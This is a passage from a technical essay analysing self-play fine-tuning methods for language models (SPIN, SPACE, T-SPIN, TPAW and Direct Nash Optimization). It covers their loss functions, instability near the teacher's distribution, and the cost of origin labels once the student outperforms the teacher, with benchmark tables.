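The result is older than SPIN. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, studied noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell data from noise. He showed that if the noise distribution changes during training, the expected gradient can match that of maximum likelihood, the principle behind supervised fine-tuning. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) gives the version closest to SPIN, which uses the logistic loss and draws noise from the current model.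 A developer who drew new rejected answers from the current model before every step would therefore get supervised fine-tuning with noisier gradients.

In the three-answer example, suppose the student has one adjustable score per answer and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The first step changes the strong student's scores in proportion to $p_{\text{teacher}}-p_t$, which is −0.30 for the good answer, +0.25 for the middling one and +0.05 for the useless one. Supervised fine-tuning, which drops the rejected answers and trains only on the teacher's, would make the same changes, so it would not protect a student that is already better. As Zeng and colleagues explain, it also minimises a KL divergence from the expert who wrote the data, so it has the same target.

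The cancellation is exact only if the rejected answers are unmodified samples from the current student. It fails if the developer samples at a lower temperature (which favours the most likely answers) or mixes in an older student's answers, as Chen and colleagues did from the second round on. Even when the cancellation is exact, it holds only on average, so a single batch can still push the student in an odd direction.

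After the first step, the student is no longer the model that wrote the rejected answers, so those answers begin to affect training. Pairs that the student already separates well also get less weight. These later steps may explain why SPIN helped where more fine-tuning did not. When Chen and colleagues gave their starting model one more pass of supervised fine-tuning, its average benchmark score fell from 58.14 to 57.23, while one round of SPIN raised it to 60.80. The two methods share a target and a first step, so the difference must come from later steps or from settings such as the learning rate.

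### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues ran SPIN for four rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested it on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, then a popular set of six tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics.

| | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | |
| After round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 |
| After round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 |
| After round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 |
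| After round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 |

Most of the improvement was on two tests. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. Scores on two others, MMLU and Winogrande, fell by less than a point. The fourth round took about ten hours of sampling and training on eight A100 GPUs and raised the average score by 0.19.

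Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit. They suggest that a changing target could take a model past the ceiling set by fixed data. Wang and colleagues also propose studying changing targets, because the best distribution may change in practice.

The scores fit the idea of a ceiling but are weak evidence for it. For the last two rounds, Chen and colleagues cut the peak learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value, and for the fourth they also raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5. Both changes reduce how much a round changes the student, so the gains would probably have shrunk even with room left to improve. We also can't find the teacher's level on the leaderboard, because the teacher was a set of chat answers, which can't be scored on GSM8K. The student could still improve, since a further stage of DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4 raised its average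 to 64.05.

### What the theorems do not cover

The theorems apply to a student that finds the exact minimum of a loss averaged over the teacher's whole distribution. A real run usually has one teacher answer per prompt and stops after a pass or two over the data. With so few answers, a student could in principle drive the loss toward zero by memorising them, without matching the teacher's distribution on new prompts.

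In practice, training can even move the student away from the teacher. When Xiao and colleagues ran SPIN on the chosen answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, the student became less likely to produce those answers, which can also happen in ordinary DPO. By the standard of supervised fine-tuning, it moved further from its target even as the SPIN loss improved. They warn that the lost probability may go to answers that neither source would write.

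A student may also lack the capacity to copy the teacher exactly, and how it compromises depends on the distance that training minimises. Xiao and colleagues explain that $\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ favours a student that covers the teacher's full range of answers, while $\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})$ favours one that concentrates on part of that range. If that part contains the teacher's better answers, the student's average quality will be higher than the teacher's.

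Even a perfect copy can outscore its teacher if it samples less randomly. In the three-answer example, a student with exactly the teacher's probabilities has a mean quality of 0.70. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling, its mean quality rises to 0.79. If it always gives its most likely answer, the mean quality is 1.

*Transcendence* (2024) analyses this effect for models trained to imitate several experts. Such a model can't beat the best expert by sampling directly from the learned distribution, but it can by sampling at a low temperature, which in effect takes a majority vote. This works only if the most common answer is right, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors be uncorrelated. If our teacher gave the middling answer half the time and the good one 40 percent of the time, always choosing the most likely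 answer would lower mean quality from 0.65 to 0.5.

A student also has knowledge that its teacher's answers never contained, which likely explains the GSM8K gain. SPIN's training data was general chat that the student had already trained on, so reusing it probably taught the student little mathematics. More plausibly, training changed how the student used abilities it had from pre-training. The theorems don't limit such gains, because they cover the distribution of answers to the training prompts, not performance on other tasks.

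Xiao and colleagues also compared a student directly with its teacher's answers. They used the logistic version of their method to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the chosen answers in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue dataset. A language model had written those answers too. The student wrote all the rejected answers, so the labels were origin labels, and training never favored the student's answer over the teacher's. On test prompts, GPT-4 still preferred the student's answer to the dataset's about 60 percent of the time. GPT-4 was the only judge, so the margin may partly reflect its stylistic preferences.

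Imitating a fixed target limits what the objective rewards, so Li and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it limits the model's capability. Once a student matches the target, and samples with the temperature unchanged, its average quality on the training prompts equals the teacher's by any measure. It may score higher on other prompts, at other temperatures or before it matches the target, but the loss doesn't reward keeping that advantage.

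## What goes wrong when the student draws level?

Some SPIN runs improve for a few rounds and then get worse. In theory, a student that matches the teacher's distribution is at SPIN's fixed point, so further rounds should leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss becoming constant. The loss is constant if the two answers in each pair are identical, but not if only their distributions are equal. Even a constant loss wouldn't explain why scores fall.

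### When the loss is constant

Identical pairs occur with short factual answers. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the prompt contains a news story and asks which song the singer Liam Payne dedicated to his grandfather. After three rounds of SPACE, their replacement for SPIN, the student's answer matches the dataset's word for word. But when the prompt asks for a summary of a poet's career, the two answers still differ after three rounds. Two independent samples of a few hundred tokens will almost never match, even if they come from the same distribution.

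When the student matches the teacher only in distribution, the symmetry argument behind SPIN's fixed point applies. By this argument, a case of Jensen's inequality, no change of parameters can bring the average loss below $\ell(0)$, its value at the current student. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, the average equals $\ell(0)$ only if the gap is zero on every pair. Training must then have changed every answer's probability by the same factor, which is 1 because probabilities sum to one. The current distribution is therefore the only minimum.

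For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 1, there are two possible answers, and both models give each one half the time. If the student's probability of the first answer rises to 0.6, the gap in pairs that contain both answers becomes 0.41 or −0.41, equally often. The loss on these pairs is then 0.51 or 0.92, so the average rises from 0.69 to 0.71.

The minimum is shallow, though, so the loss holds the student in place only weakly. For small gaps, the average loss rises by about $\lambda^2V/4$, where $V$ is the variance of the answers' log-ratios to the previous round. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $V$ is 1, the rise is only 0.0025.

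With other loss functions, the training objective can be completely flat when the two distributions are equal. The linear loss $\ell(z)=-z$ averages to zero for any parameters, and the hinge loss is flat as long as every gap lies between −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues also print SPIN's loss as the difference between two losses, one for each answer, which would be constant too. But Chen and colleagues apply a single logistic loss to the difference between the rewards. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* prints the formula correctly, but gets a constant by assuming that the answers are identical.

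In any case, a constant loss can't move the student, so if scores fall, something else must be moving it.

### Learning which answer was whose

Training on finite data can still change a student that has drawn level with the teacher. The Jensen argument concerns an average over all the answers that the dataset and the student could give. A real round usually has one answer from each per prompt, and trains on each pair more than once. The labels stay the same each time, so the student can lower the loss by memorising which text is "chosen" and which is "rejected", even if both came from the same distribution. The loss on the training pairs then falls below $\log 2$, but the average loss on new pairs can't, because the student has learned only noise.

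The developer can also introduce real differences by accident. If the student samples at a low temperature, or if the software cuts its answers off at a maximum length, the rejected answers differ from the dataset's even when the two models' distributions match. A student as good as the teacher may also write in a different style or at a different length. Small differences like these add up over a long answer, since raising each token's probability by 2 percent makes a 300-token answer about 380 times as likely.

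There is some evidence that memorisation does little harm early on. Chen and colleagues kept training on the first round's pairs and found that most of the improvement came in the first two passes. Later passes added a little, and the average score did not fall. Wang and colleagues found a similar plateau with SPACE. But both tests used the first round, when the student still had real differences to learn.

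### Steps that overshoot

The student can also overshoot the target, even with unlimited data. To see why, take two answers $a$ and $b$, and measure how far the student's preference between them is from the teacher's:

$$d_t=\log\frac{p_t(a)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(a)}-\log\frac{p_t(b)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(b)}$$

A round that finds the exact minimum averages the two models' log-probabilities, with weight $1/\lambda$ on the teacher's, so

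$$d_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)d_t$$

The difference shrinks only if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, so $\lambda$ must be greater than one half. The table shows what happens when there are only two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, and the student gives $a$ with probability 0.55 while the teacher gives it with probability 0.50.

| $\lambda$ | Factor per round | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
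|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.540 | 0.532 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.513 | 0.506 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.425 | 0.611 | 0.337 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

In the last row, $d$ starts at $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20, so the best gap in implicit reward is −0.20. But the implicit reward is 0.1 times the log-ratio, so the student has to change its log-odds by −2.0 to produce that gap. This takes $d$ to −1.8, and the next round takes it to 16, where a student that started out nearly right gives one answer almost every time.

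Chen and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.1 for their first three rounds. At that value, exact training would have multiplied the student's errors by −9 in each round, yet the student's scores rose every time. They advise raising $\lambda$ for stability as the student approaches the teacher, but they don't derive a threshold.

The likely explanation is that no round came close to its minimum. The first took about 1,560 steps at a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. If a round covers only a fraction $s$ of the distance to the minimum, measured in log-probabilities, it multiplies the student's error by $1-s/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, covering 5 percent of the distance halves the error, covering 10 percent eliminates it, and covering more than 20 percent makes it grow. The learning rate and the number of steps thus limit each update, as a larger $\lambda$ would in theory. The fraction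 probably varies between features of an answer. Those that change quickly, such as typical length, may overshoot the target while others are still approaching it.

### How often does SPIN decline?

Wang and colleagues ran five rounds of SPIN on Mistral-7B. The average over ten tests peaked at 49.33 in the third round, which they number iteration 2, and ended at 48.57. The GSM8K score dipped to 32.85 in the second round, rose to 40.26 in the third, and fell to 34.70 by the fifth. We would expect this zigzag from overshooting. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the choice of questions could account for a change of a point or two, but not for swings of five to seven points.

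Differences between training runs could be larger. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, which has the same first author as Wang and colleagues' paper, also ran SPIN on Zephyr-7B. The two papers report the same third-round scores on all eight tests they share. By the fifth round, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, had fallen from 14.46 to 11.75 in one paper and risen to 22.88 in the other. The average over the shared tests fell by 1.3 points in Wang and colleagues' run and by 0.3 in the other.

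The choice of rejected answers also matters. Chen and colleagues added the previous round's samples to the rejected answers, as SPIN's official code does. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* that this mixing reduces the instability. The two papers that report a decline describe using only the latest student's answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed the official code with two other models in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*. The table gives the average score in each run, and scores are comparable only within a row because the tests differ.

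| SPIN run | Older answers mixed in? | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Zephyr-7B | Yes | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | |
| Official code, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 56.28 | 57.13 | 57.26 | 57.47 | 57.61 | |
| Official code, Llama3.1-8B | Yes | 63.93 | 64.82 | 64.73 | 64.80 | 64.88 | |
| SPACE paper, Mistral-7B | No | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
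| SPACE paper, Zephyr-7B | No | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| T-SPIN paper, Zephyr-7B | No | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |

The runs that mix in older answers level off, while the runs without them decline after the third round. This suggests that the decline depends on how a developer runs SPIN and isn't inevitable once the student draws level. However, the runs may also differ in $\lambda$ and learning rate, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the older answers. Wang and colleagues don't give the $\lambda$ of their SPIN runs.

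It is also unclear whether the students in the declining runs had drawn level, because neither paper measures how closely their answers matched the dataset's when the scores peaked. Mistral-7B started without chat training and at first answered the question about Liam Payne with a numbered list of four songs. Three rounds with 50,000 prompts may not have been enough for it to match the dataset's distribution.

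### The margin grows as the chosen answer becomes less likely

Wang and colleagues also tracked the implicit rewards during SPIN's first round. The margin between the dataset's answers and the student's grew steadily, as it should. But the reward of the dataset's answers fell, which means training had made the student less likely to write the answers it was supposed to imitate. The margin grew only because the reward of the student's own answers fell faster.

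As in ordinary DPO, the loss allows this fall, because rewards of 1 and −1 give the same loss as −5 and −7. The fall began in the first round, so the student drawing level can't be its only cause, but drawing level may make it worse. Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the chosen answer loses more probability when the two answers are very similar. If the answers share most of their wording, pushing down the rejected one also pushes down much of the chosen one. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, the reward for the dataset answers was still negative and falling in the fourth round unless the researchers added a correction.

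*Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports a related mismatch in SPIN's second round. In nearly half of the samples, a higher reward went with a lower probability. The paper treats this as a flaw because a model generates text according to probability, not reward, but some mismatch is normal. The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the last round, and a model usually gives its own samples a higher probability than another writer's. A dataset answer can therefore gain probability and still be less likely than the student's. The fall in the dataset answers' own reward is more worrying.

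### SPACE scores each answer separately

SPACE replaces the gap with two classification problems. The model has to recognise the dataset's answer as real and its own as synthetic, and the loss scores each decision separately. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y))+\log\sigma(-r(y'))\big],\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}$$

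SPACE's loss is 0.63 for rewards of 1 and −1, and 5.01 for rewards of −5 and −7. SPIN's logistic loss would be 0.13 in both cases. If the two answers are identical, SPACE's loss is lowest when $r$ is zero, so it holds that answer's probability at its previous value. SPIN's loss doesn't constrain that probability.

The reward of the dataset's answers rose in SPACE's first round and then stayed near zero. The average score on Mistral-7B rose in every round and reached 52.43 after five. IFEval improved from 23.63 to 35.90 and GSM8K from 37.68 to 46.02. On Zephyr-7B the final average was 49.00, only 0.75 above SPIN's best. Wang and colleagues also adapted two other gap-based losses, IPO and SimPO, to self-play. On Mistral-7B, neither improved the average by a full point.

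These are good results, but stability near the target explains only part of them. SPACE already led SPIN by 1.67 points on Mistral-7B after the first round, when the student had barely begun to approach the dataset. SPACE also has no $\lambda$ in its reward, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda=1$. An exact round then takes the student all the way to the teacher's distribution, as it would in SPIN with $\lambda=1$. Comparing SPACE with SPIN at that setting would show how much the separate terms contribute.

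SPACE seems to cure the instability, but its target is still the dataset's distribution, so the ceiling stays in place.

### T-SPIN adds the original model's answers

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* adds a third answer to each pair, written by the model before any self-play. Its method, T-SPIN, ranks the dataset's answer $y$ above the current student's answer $y'$, and $y'$ above the original model's answer $y_0$:

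$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the log-probabilities and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new comparison. Even if $y$ and $y'$ become identical, the student can learn from the difference between $y'$ and $y_0$. This comparison relies on another origin label, which assumes the current student writes better than the original model. That label is also wrong if self-play has made the student worse.

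T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so its reward depends directly on an answer's probability. Zephyr-7B's average score rose from 38.56 to 43.47 over five rounds of T-SPIN without a decline. Supervised fine-tuning on four times as many dataset answers reached 42.01.

An ablation makes the paper's explanation less convincing. Without the comparison with the original model's answers, the average still rose to 41.79 by the fifth round. Individual tests were less steady, and GSM8K dropped from 36.20 to 29.89 in the second round before recovering. The comparison clearly helped, but the late decline in the average disappeared even without it. Dropping the reference model may have done more to prevent that decline, since a version of T-SPIN that kept the reference model scored lower in every round.

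Dropping it has a drawback in theory, because a student that matches the dataset no longer stays there. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the dataset and the student both give the first with probability 0.8, while the original model gave it with probability 0.5. With the paper's settings of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, an exact round would move the student to 0.54, and later rounds would settle at about 0.67. The shift happens because T-SPIN replaces SPIN's penalty for moving away from the previous student with a bonus for entropy, which favours spreading probability over more answers. Short training runs probably prevent most of it. Either way, the target is still the dataset's distribution or a flatter version of it, so the dataset still limits how far the student can improve.

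### Older opponents and teams

A simpler remedy is to mix older students' answers into the rejected set. Alami and colleagues tested this with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2b. After three rounds, the average score was 47.60 when the rejected answers came from the last two students and 46.69 when they came only from the latest. The GSM8K scores were 21.23 and 18.12, respectively. The two setups are identical in the first round, since only the original model exists, but their GSM8K scores still differed by 1.1 points. That gap is a rough estimate of the noise, and the final GSM8K gap of 3.11 points is nearly three times as large.

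The step-size calculation suggests why mixing might help. If half the rejected answers come from the previous student, then close to the teacher an exact round gives

$$d_{t+1}\approx d_t-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,(d_t+d_{t-1})$$

This still diverges when $\lambda$ is below one half, but more slowly. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, errors grow by a factor of about 2.2 per round instead of 9. The teacher's distribution remains the fixed point, so mixing doesn't change the target. Alami and colleagues also tried sampling from all past students equally. This seemed to help with writing and science questions on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

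They combined mixing with a pull toward the original model. Their reference model multiplies the previous student's probabilities, raised to the power 0.95, by the original model's, raised to the power 0.05, and rescales the result. Exact training would settle at a blend of the dataset's distribution and the original model's. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the original model's log-probabilities get about 0.5 percent of the weight, so the ceiling barely moves. When they strengthened the pull by lowering the previous student's exponent below 0.8, the new student stayed too close to the original model and its scores hardly improved.

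TPAW, a method from Li and colleagues, uses the student's three latest versions both to supply rejected answers and as reference models. Every pair therefore has three margins, and the one on which the student does worst gets the most weight. A second adjustment addresses the falling reward of the dataset's answers. If a dataset answer has become less likely than under one of the older versions, the loss multiplies its negative reward by 6. With this correction, the reward rose during training and ended above zero.

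After four rounds on Llama3.1-8B, TPAW averaged 65.77 on the six tests in the table above, compared with SPIN's 64.88. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the difference was only 0.15 points. The difference was larger when Li and colleagues trained the Qwen model on GSM8K's own training problems, where TPAW reached 56.94 percent accuracy and SPIN 54.59. Removing the team lowered performance more than removing either adjustment. Teams of more than three did slightly worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the weaker answers of early versions.

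TPAW still always prefers the dataset's answer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's quality limits the method's performance. The sixfold weight could even make that limit harder to exceed. It helps a student that has drifted below the dataset's level, but it also pulls back a student that has moved away from the dataset's answers because it has found better ones.

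## What happens when the student's answers are better?

If we read an origin label as a claim that the teacher's answer is better, the share of wrong labels equals the student win rate $w$, the share of comparisons in which the student's answer is better. When $w$ is above one half, a developer would get more accurate labels by swapping every pair. $w$ has no effect on the loss, but it shows how often imitating the teacher conflicts with writing a better answer.

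### Errors that always favour the teacher

Preference training can cope with many wrong labels if the errors are random. Suppose judges prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $P$, and someone then flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of labels in favour of $a$ becomes

$$\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)$$

With 30 percent of the labels flipped, an answer preferred 80 percent of the time appears to be preferred 62 percent of the time. The better answer still wins most comparisons, so a developer with enough pairs can recover the right order as long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

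Every error in the origin labels favours the teacher, so collecting more pairs doesn't average the errors out. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes errors like these with a noise function, which gives each pair its own probability of a flipped label. For an origin label, that probability is 0 if the teacher's answer is better and 1 if the student's is. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests preference training with random flips and with length-dependent flips that favour shorter answers. Origin labels resemble the length-dependent flips, except that the errors depend on who wrote each answer rather than on its length.

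This is why the damage can start well before the student matches the teacher overall. Suppose 80 percent of the prompts ask for advice and 20 percent ask for code, and the student wins 20 percent of comparisons on advice and 70 percent on code. Overall, $w$ is 30 percent, so the teacher still looks like a safe choice. But most labels on the coding prompts are wrong, and training pulls the student toward worse code than it already writes.

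Training on a correct label can still make the student worse. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine chosen answers that score about 8 out of 10 and rejected ones that score about 6. A student that usually scores 9 may get worse if training makes the chosen answers more likely. With origin labels, this can happen whenever a good student gives an unusually weak answer and the teacher's answer is better than that one but still below the student's usual level. Judged labels don't prevent the problem if both answers come from other models. In the UltraFeedback dataset, about 80 percent of the winning answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the student in the paper's experiments.

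### What the first step rewards

Judged labels change what training rewards, starting with the first step of a round. With origin labels, that step is on average the same as a step of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence for SPIN with a linear loss, where it holds at every step if the rejected answers come from the current model.

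Now suppose a judge compares two answers that both come from the student. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ beats another of the student's own answers. At the start of a round, when every gap in implicit reward is zero, the expected gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla L=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\big[(2q(y)-1)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Answers that win more than half the time become more likely, and the others become less likely. For the strong student in the three-answer example, this step raises the good answer's score by 0.32, whereas origin labels lowered it by 0.30.

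*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for Online IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one and samples both answers from the current model. On average, each update follows the gradient of the model's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) interprets the same update as a policy gradient, a standard form of reinforcement learning, with two samples per group. DPO's first step has the same direction as Online IPO's when the student is its own reference model, but Calandriello and colleagues show that online DPO generally has a different objective.

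Training with Online IPO stops when the model satisfies

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi)/\tau\big)$$

where $P(y\succ\pi)$ is the chance that $y$ beats an answer from the model itself, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula contains the judge's preferences and the reference model but no teacher. The judge's mistakes still limit the result.

A developer can also keep the teacher's answers but allow them to lose to the student's. Let $u(t)$ be the probability that teacher answer $t$ beats a student answer, and let $v(y)$ be the probability that student answer $y$ beats a teacher answer. If we repeat the calculation for pairs of one teacher answer and one student answer, each answer gets a weight at the first step, which raises the answer's probability if positive and lowers it if negative.

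| Rule | Weight on teacher answer $t$ | Weight on student answer $y$ | Average weight on teacher answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher always wins | $1$ | $-1$ | $1$ |
| Keep only the pairs that the teacher wins | $u(t)$ | $v(y)-1$ | $1-w$ |
| The judge decides every pair | $2u(t)-1$ | $2v(y)-1$ | $1-2w$ |

The −1 in the first row has no effect on average because it applies equally to all of the student's answers. In the other two rows, the student's winning answers gain relative to its losing ones, and they gain twice as much when the judge decides every pair. The last column shows how strongly each rule pulls the student toward the teacher. This pull stays at full strength however good the student gets if the teacher always wins, but if the judge decides, the average pull falls to zero when the student matches the teacher and reverses when the student is better. Even then, a teacher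 answer that usually beats the student's still has a positive weight.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, compared these three rules in an experiment. Their method, DNO, takes its name from the Nash equilibrium of a game between two models, each trying to write the answer that a judge prefers. A judge's preferences can run in a circle, with $a$ beating $b$, $b$ beating $c$ and $c$ beating $a$, so no single score per answer can represent them. DNO aims instead for a model that no other model beats more than half the time. It defines an answer's reward $r_t(y)$ as its win rate against the current student, and its ideal update is

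$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(r_t(y)/\eta\big)$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a smaller change. The updated model wins at least half of its comparisons with the previous one. This guarantee covers only the ideal update, and it doesn't promise that the student will ever beat a teacher.

In practice, Rosset and colleagues approximate the update with ordinary DPO on carefully selected pairs. A round goes like this:

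1. The student writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo, the teacher, supplies a sixth.
2. GPT-4-Turbo also acts as the annotator. It reads the six answers together and scores each on a six-point scale.
3. Any answer with a score of 5 or 6 can be the chosen one, whoever wrote it. The rejected answer must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the student wrote the chosen answer.
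4. The student trains on these pairs and a sample of pairs from earlier rounds, with its own current version as the reference model.

The margin for student wins is smaller because a student answer could seldom beat the teacher's by more than one point, since the teacher rarely scored below 5.

The student was Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each of the three rounds used about 20,000 new prompts from UltraFeedback. The table shows how many new pairs of each type the annotator's scores produced.

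| Round | Teacher beats student | Student beats teacher | Student beats student | Student answers, out of five, that beat the teacher's | Average score, student / teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 | 0.49 | 3.46 / 4.99 |
| 2 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 | 1.22 | 4.61 / 4.62 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 | 1.90 | 5.25 / 4.59 |

By the third round, pairs that the student won outnumbered pairs that the teacher won by more than four to one, but the student won only 38 percent of its comparisons with the teacher. That was an average of 1.90 of its five answers, up from 10 percent of comparisons in the first round and 24 percent in the second. The pair counts exaggerate the student's lead because it needed only a one-point advantage to win a pair, while the teacher needed two. Of about 99,000 comparisons, the student won some 38,000, and only 7,100 became teacher-wins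 pairs. Most of the rest must have been ties or narrow wins for the teacher. If ties counted as half a win, the student could well have won more than half the comparisons, as its higher average score suggests.

The student's wins were also concentrated on certain prompts. In the first round, it won about 10 percent of comparisons. If its chance of winning had been the same on every prompt, at least one of its five answers would have beaten the teacher's on about 40 percent of prompts. Instead, this happened on 15.9 percent of prompts, and on those about three of the five answers won. All five faced the same teacher answer, so the student may have won on some of these prompts because the teacher happened to write a weak one. Origin labels would still have been mostly wrong on this minority of prompts from the beginning.

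### Three rules with the same teacher

Rosset and colleagues ran two restricted versions alongside full DNO. In their re-implementation of SPIN, the teacher's answer automatically counted as better than every student answer. In DNO-Restrictive, the annotator scored the answers as usual, but the student trained only on pairs in which the teacher's answer outscored the student's by the required margin.

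Their main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own answers. The test also gives a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and GSM8K scores are the share of problems solved.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
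|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 6.99 | 10.76 | 6.88 | 0.635 |
| Teacher always wins (SPIN) | 16.13 | 16.18 | 7.55 | 0.448 |
| Only confirmed teacher wins (DNO-Restrictive) | 19.21 | 21.61 | 7.46 | – |
| All judged pairs (DNO) | 24.97 | 22.59 | 7.48 | 0.542 |

Even the always-teacher rule more than doubled the win rate, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers raised it only to 7.96 percent. A rule with many wrong labels can still be useful when the student starts far behind. But the student trained with this rule scored almost nine points below full DNO on the raw win rate, and about six points below after length control. There was no such gap on MT-Bench, though it has only 80 questions.

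Rosset and colleagues suspect that wrong labels caused the shortfall. In the third round, the always-teacher rule would have created about 100,000 pairs, but the annotator confirmed only 9,900 clear teacher wins in the restrictive run. Many of the other 90,000 pairs would have been ties or narrow teacher wins, so not all of their labels were wrong. Dropping these pairs can help even when a judge has checked all the labels. In a separate test, Rosset and colleagues trained one model on all 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on the 42,000 with a clear difference in score. The model trained on fewer pairs had a win rate of 11.60 percent, compared with 9.60 percent for the other.

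The drop in GSM8K scores is harder to attribute to wrong labels. Accuracy fell by nearly 19 points under the always-teacher rule, but also by 9 under full DNO. GPT-4-Turbo was much better at mathematics than a 7-billion-parameter student, so its answers to mathematics prompts should usually have been the better ones. More likely, training on mostly general instructions changed how the student approached these problems, and the always-teacher rule changed it more. GSM8K accuracy rose in the original SPIN experiments, but that student started below 27 percent, so its score had less room to fall. The average over six reasoning and knowledge tests, including GSM8K, still rose slightly in both of Rosset and colleagues' runs, from 0.652 to 0.660 with SPIN and 0.675 with DNO.

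### An independent re-implementation

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-implementation of DNO based on runs from 2024. One student was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o supplied the teacher's answers and scored all the candidates. The evaluation used AlpacaEval's prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and both GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613 as opponents. The table gives win rates in percent, and "LC" means length-controlled.

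| Training | LC, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | LC, against GPT-4-0613 | Raw, against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.71 | 35.51 | 49.64 | 62.19 | 2,237 |
| Teacher always wins | 35.17 | 41.99 | 50.30 | 66.81 | 3,207 |
| Only confirmed teacher wins | 37.98 | 38.62 | 60.16 | 60.51 | 4,802 |
| All judged pairs | 43.90 | 41.77 | 69.46 | 64.21 | 5,324 |

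After length control, the always-teacher rule scored 8.73 points below the full rule against GPT-4o. Against the older GPT-4-0613, it scored 19.16 points below the full rule and barely better than no training. The order of the three rules matches Rosset and colleagues' result.

The always-teacher rule shows no such loss in raw win rate: it was about level with the full rule against GPT-4o (41.99 to 41.77) and 2.6 points ahead against GPT-4-0613. Its whole disadvantage therefore comes from the length adjustment, which raised the full rule's score against GPT-4o to 43.90 and lowered the always-teacher rule's to 35.17. The full rule's answers were also the longest, averaging more than twice the length of the starting student's, and Tsai and colleagues have not validated the adjustment for answers this long.

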